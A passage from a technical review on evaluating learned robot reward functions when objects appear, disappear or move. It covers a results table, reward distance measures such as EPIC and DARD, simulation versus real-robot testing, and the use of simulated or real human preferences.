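| Phone arrives | 30% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Laptop leaves | 20% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Pencil moves | 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The win rates after the first three changes exactly match the formula's prediction for a reward that doesn't respond, but the controls show that the causes differ.

When the laptop moves during the task, giving the reward the true object positions restores the win rate. The reward also works if the laptop is in its new place from the start. The reward's weights are therefore fine, and the failure occurs because the robot records the laptop's position once and never updates it.

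Neither true positions nor timing makes a difference for the phone. The reward has no term for phones, so it needs a new feature.

When the laptop disappears, the robot scores 0.77 while it still avoids the missing laptop, but only 0.66 once its input is updated. The score probably drops because the zeros in the empty slot represent a laptop at the robot's base. Updating the positions at every step would therefore improve the result in the first row and worsen the one in the third, unless the designers also add a number that shows whether each object is present. A single success rate averaged over all the events could rise after this change and hide the worse result.

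### Reward distances

Researchers have been comparing rewards directly, without training a policy, since at least 2020. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It treats two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other, or if they differ only by potential shaping, a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) like the one FLORA adds for progress. EPIC removes the shaping by subtracting averages, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

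D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The researchers proved that the regret from using one reward in place of the other is at most

16K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward. K is large if the chosen transitions under-represent those that the best policies would use. The bound holds even when the transition dynamics change, which makes it attractive for changing scenes. In a maze experiment, distances calculated in one maze also predicted how well policies trained on the rewards did after the researchers moved a wall.

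Measuring a learned reward's distance from the true reward can mislead if the transitions are poorly chosen. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gave a larger bonus. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's route, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movement. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly. In the mug scene, a reward that ignores phones would likewise have a distance of zero from the true reward if no phone appeared in the data.

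Including a few phones isn't enough, because the distance is an average. Suppose the event affects 1 per cent of transitions, and the learned reward is unrelated to the true reward on those transitions but matches it perfectly on the rest. If the scores vary equally in both parts, the correlation is about 0.99 and the distance only about 0.07.

EPIC also compares rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learned reward may give arbitrary values there. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose transitions that are at least nearly possible. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls, so the scene kept changing during the task. A reward fitted to correct values had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the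 true reward, almost as if the two were unrelated. Its DARD distance of 0.03 was a better guide, because policies trained on the fitted reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward.

DARD assumes that the environment will behave in use much as it did during the comparison. That assumption is reasonable for balls that bounce predictably. But if DARD's model of the environment keeps laptops in place, it won't compare the rewards in cases where somebody moves one. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. This happens when time steps are small and the reward varies smoothly with distance, as a penalty for carrying a mug near a laptop does.

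Later work has extended these distances. *STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework and compares many variants, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers data that cover few of the possible transitions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank whole trajectories, a measure close to a pairwise win rate. It does this partly because training policies took too much compute.

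Any of these measures would be more useful here if researchers calculated it separately for the original scene and for each kind of change. The paired test also avoids the problem of shaping. Without discounting, shaping adds only the difference between Φ at the end of a motion and Φ at its start. If every motion starts at the same point and finishes in the same state, that difference is constant, so shaping doesn't change the ranking.

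### Simulation or a real robot?

Only a simulator can return to exactly the same moment and change one object. It also provides the objects' true positions, which two of the controls require. But simulated events can be simpler than real ones. In LIBERO-MAX, some changes happen abruptly, whereas a person who moves a laptop reaches across the table, blocks part of the camera's view and takes a second or two.

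Real trials are also slow, so studies tend to run few of them. After real drops in ReViP's cup task, π0 succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and ReViP in 8 of 10. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 12 to 74 per cent and 44 to 97 per cent, overlap widely. Testing six kinds of change with ten trials each would leave similar uncertainty about each kind.

Testing a reward can take less robot time than testing a policy, because the reward only has to score recordings. Researchers could guide the arm by hand along thirty paths, recording its positions once for each path. If the reward takes positions as input, they could then combine those paths with table layouts measured before and after an event. If it takes images, they would have to film each path in both layouts, because the objects must appear in the images.

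It makes sense to find faults in the reward in simulation first, then test the perception system on a smaller set of real events. The simulated set needn't be huge either. A fixed tenth of LIBERO-MAX reproduced every policy's overall success rates and losses to within 2.4 points, although the full set is better for studying single events. When deciding how large the test should be, the number of scenes matters more than the number of pairs. The 435 pairs from one table share the same objects and thirty motions, so they provide little evidence about other tables.

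### Simulated or real people?

A simulated person has an exact ground-truth reward, so researchers can calculate regret and know which pairs should reverse. But if the person cares only about features already on the robot's list, the test can't reveal a missing feature. At least some simulated people should therefore care about things outside that list, such as phones or wet patches, and the designers of the reward shouldn't know which.

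Real people can show whether the chosen preferences are realistic, but they don't supply a numerical reward. Researchers can instead show them two motions in the original scene and the same two in the changed scene, and ask which they prefer each time. People also answer inconsistently. The person in the first section's example chose the better path about 82 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward would match only about 82 per cent of that person's answers. Asking some questions twice would help researchers estimate this limit.

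A real person's preferences may also change with the scene. Somebody who sees a phone next to the coffee may start to worry about the laptop too. If researchers take the ground truth only from answers about the original table, they will mistake this change for an error in the learned reward, so they need answers about both scenes.

Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data, then comparing other rewards with it. For distances such as EPIC, using the stand-in changes the measured distance by no more than the distance between the stand-in and the true reward. But a stand-in trained only on still scenes could share the faults of the rewards it's used to evaluate, so its data would have to include choices people made after objects appeared, disappeared and moved.

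Asking people about random pairs would waste much of their time. If an event reverses 30 per cent of the pairs, only about 15 of 50 random questions would be about a reversed pair. Researchers can raise that share by choosing motions that pass close to the object in one scene but not in the other.
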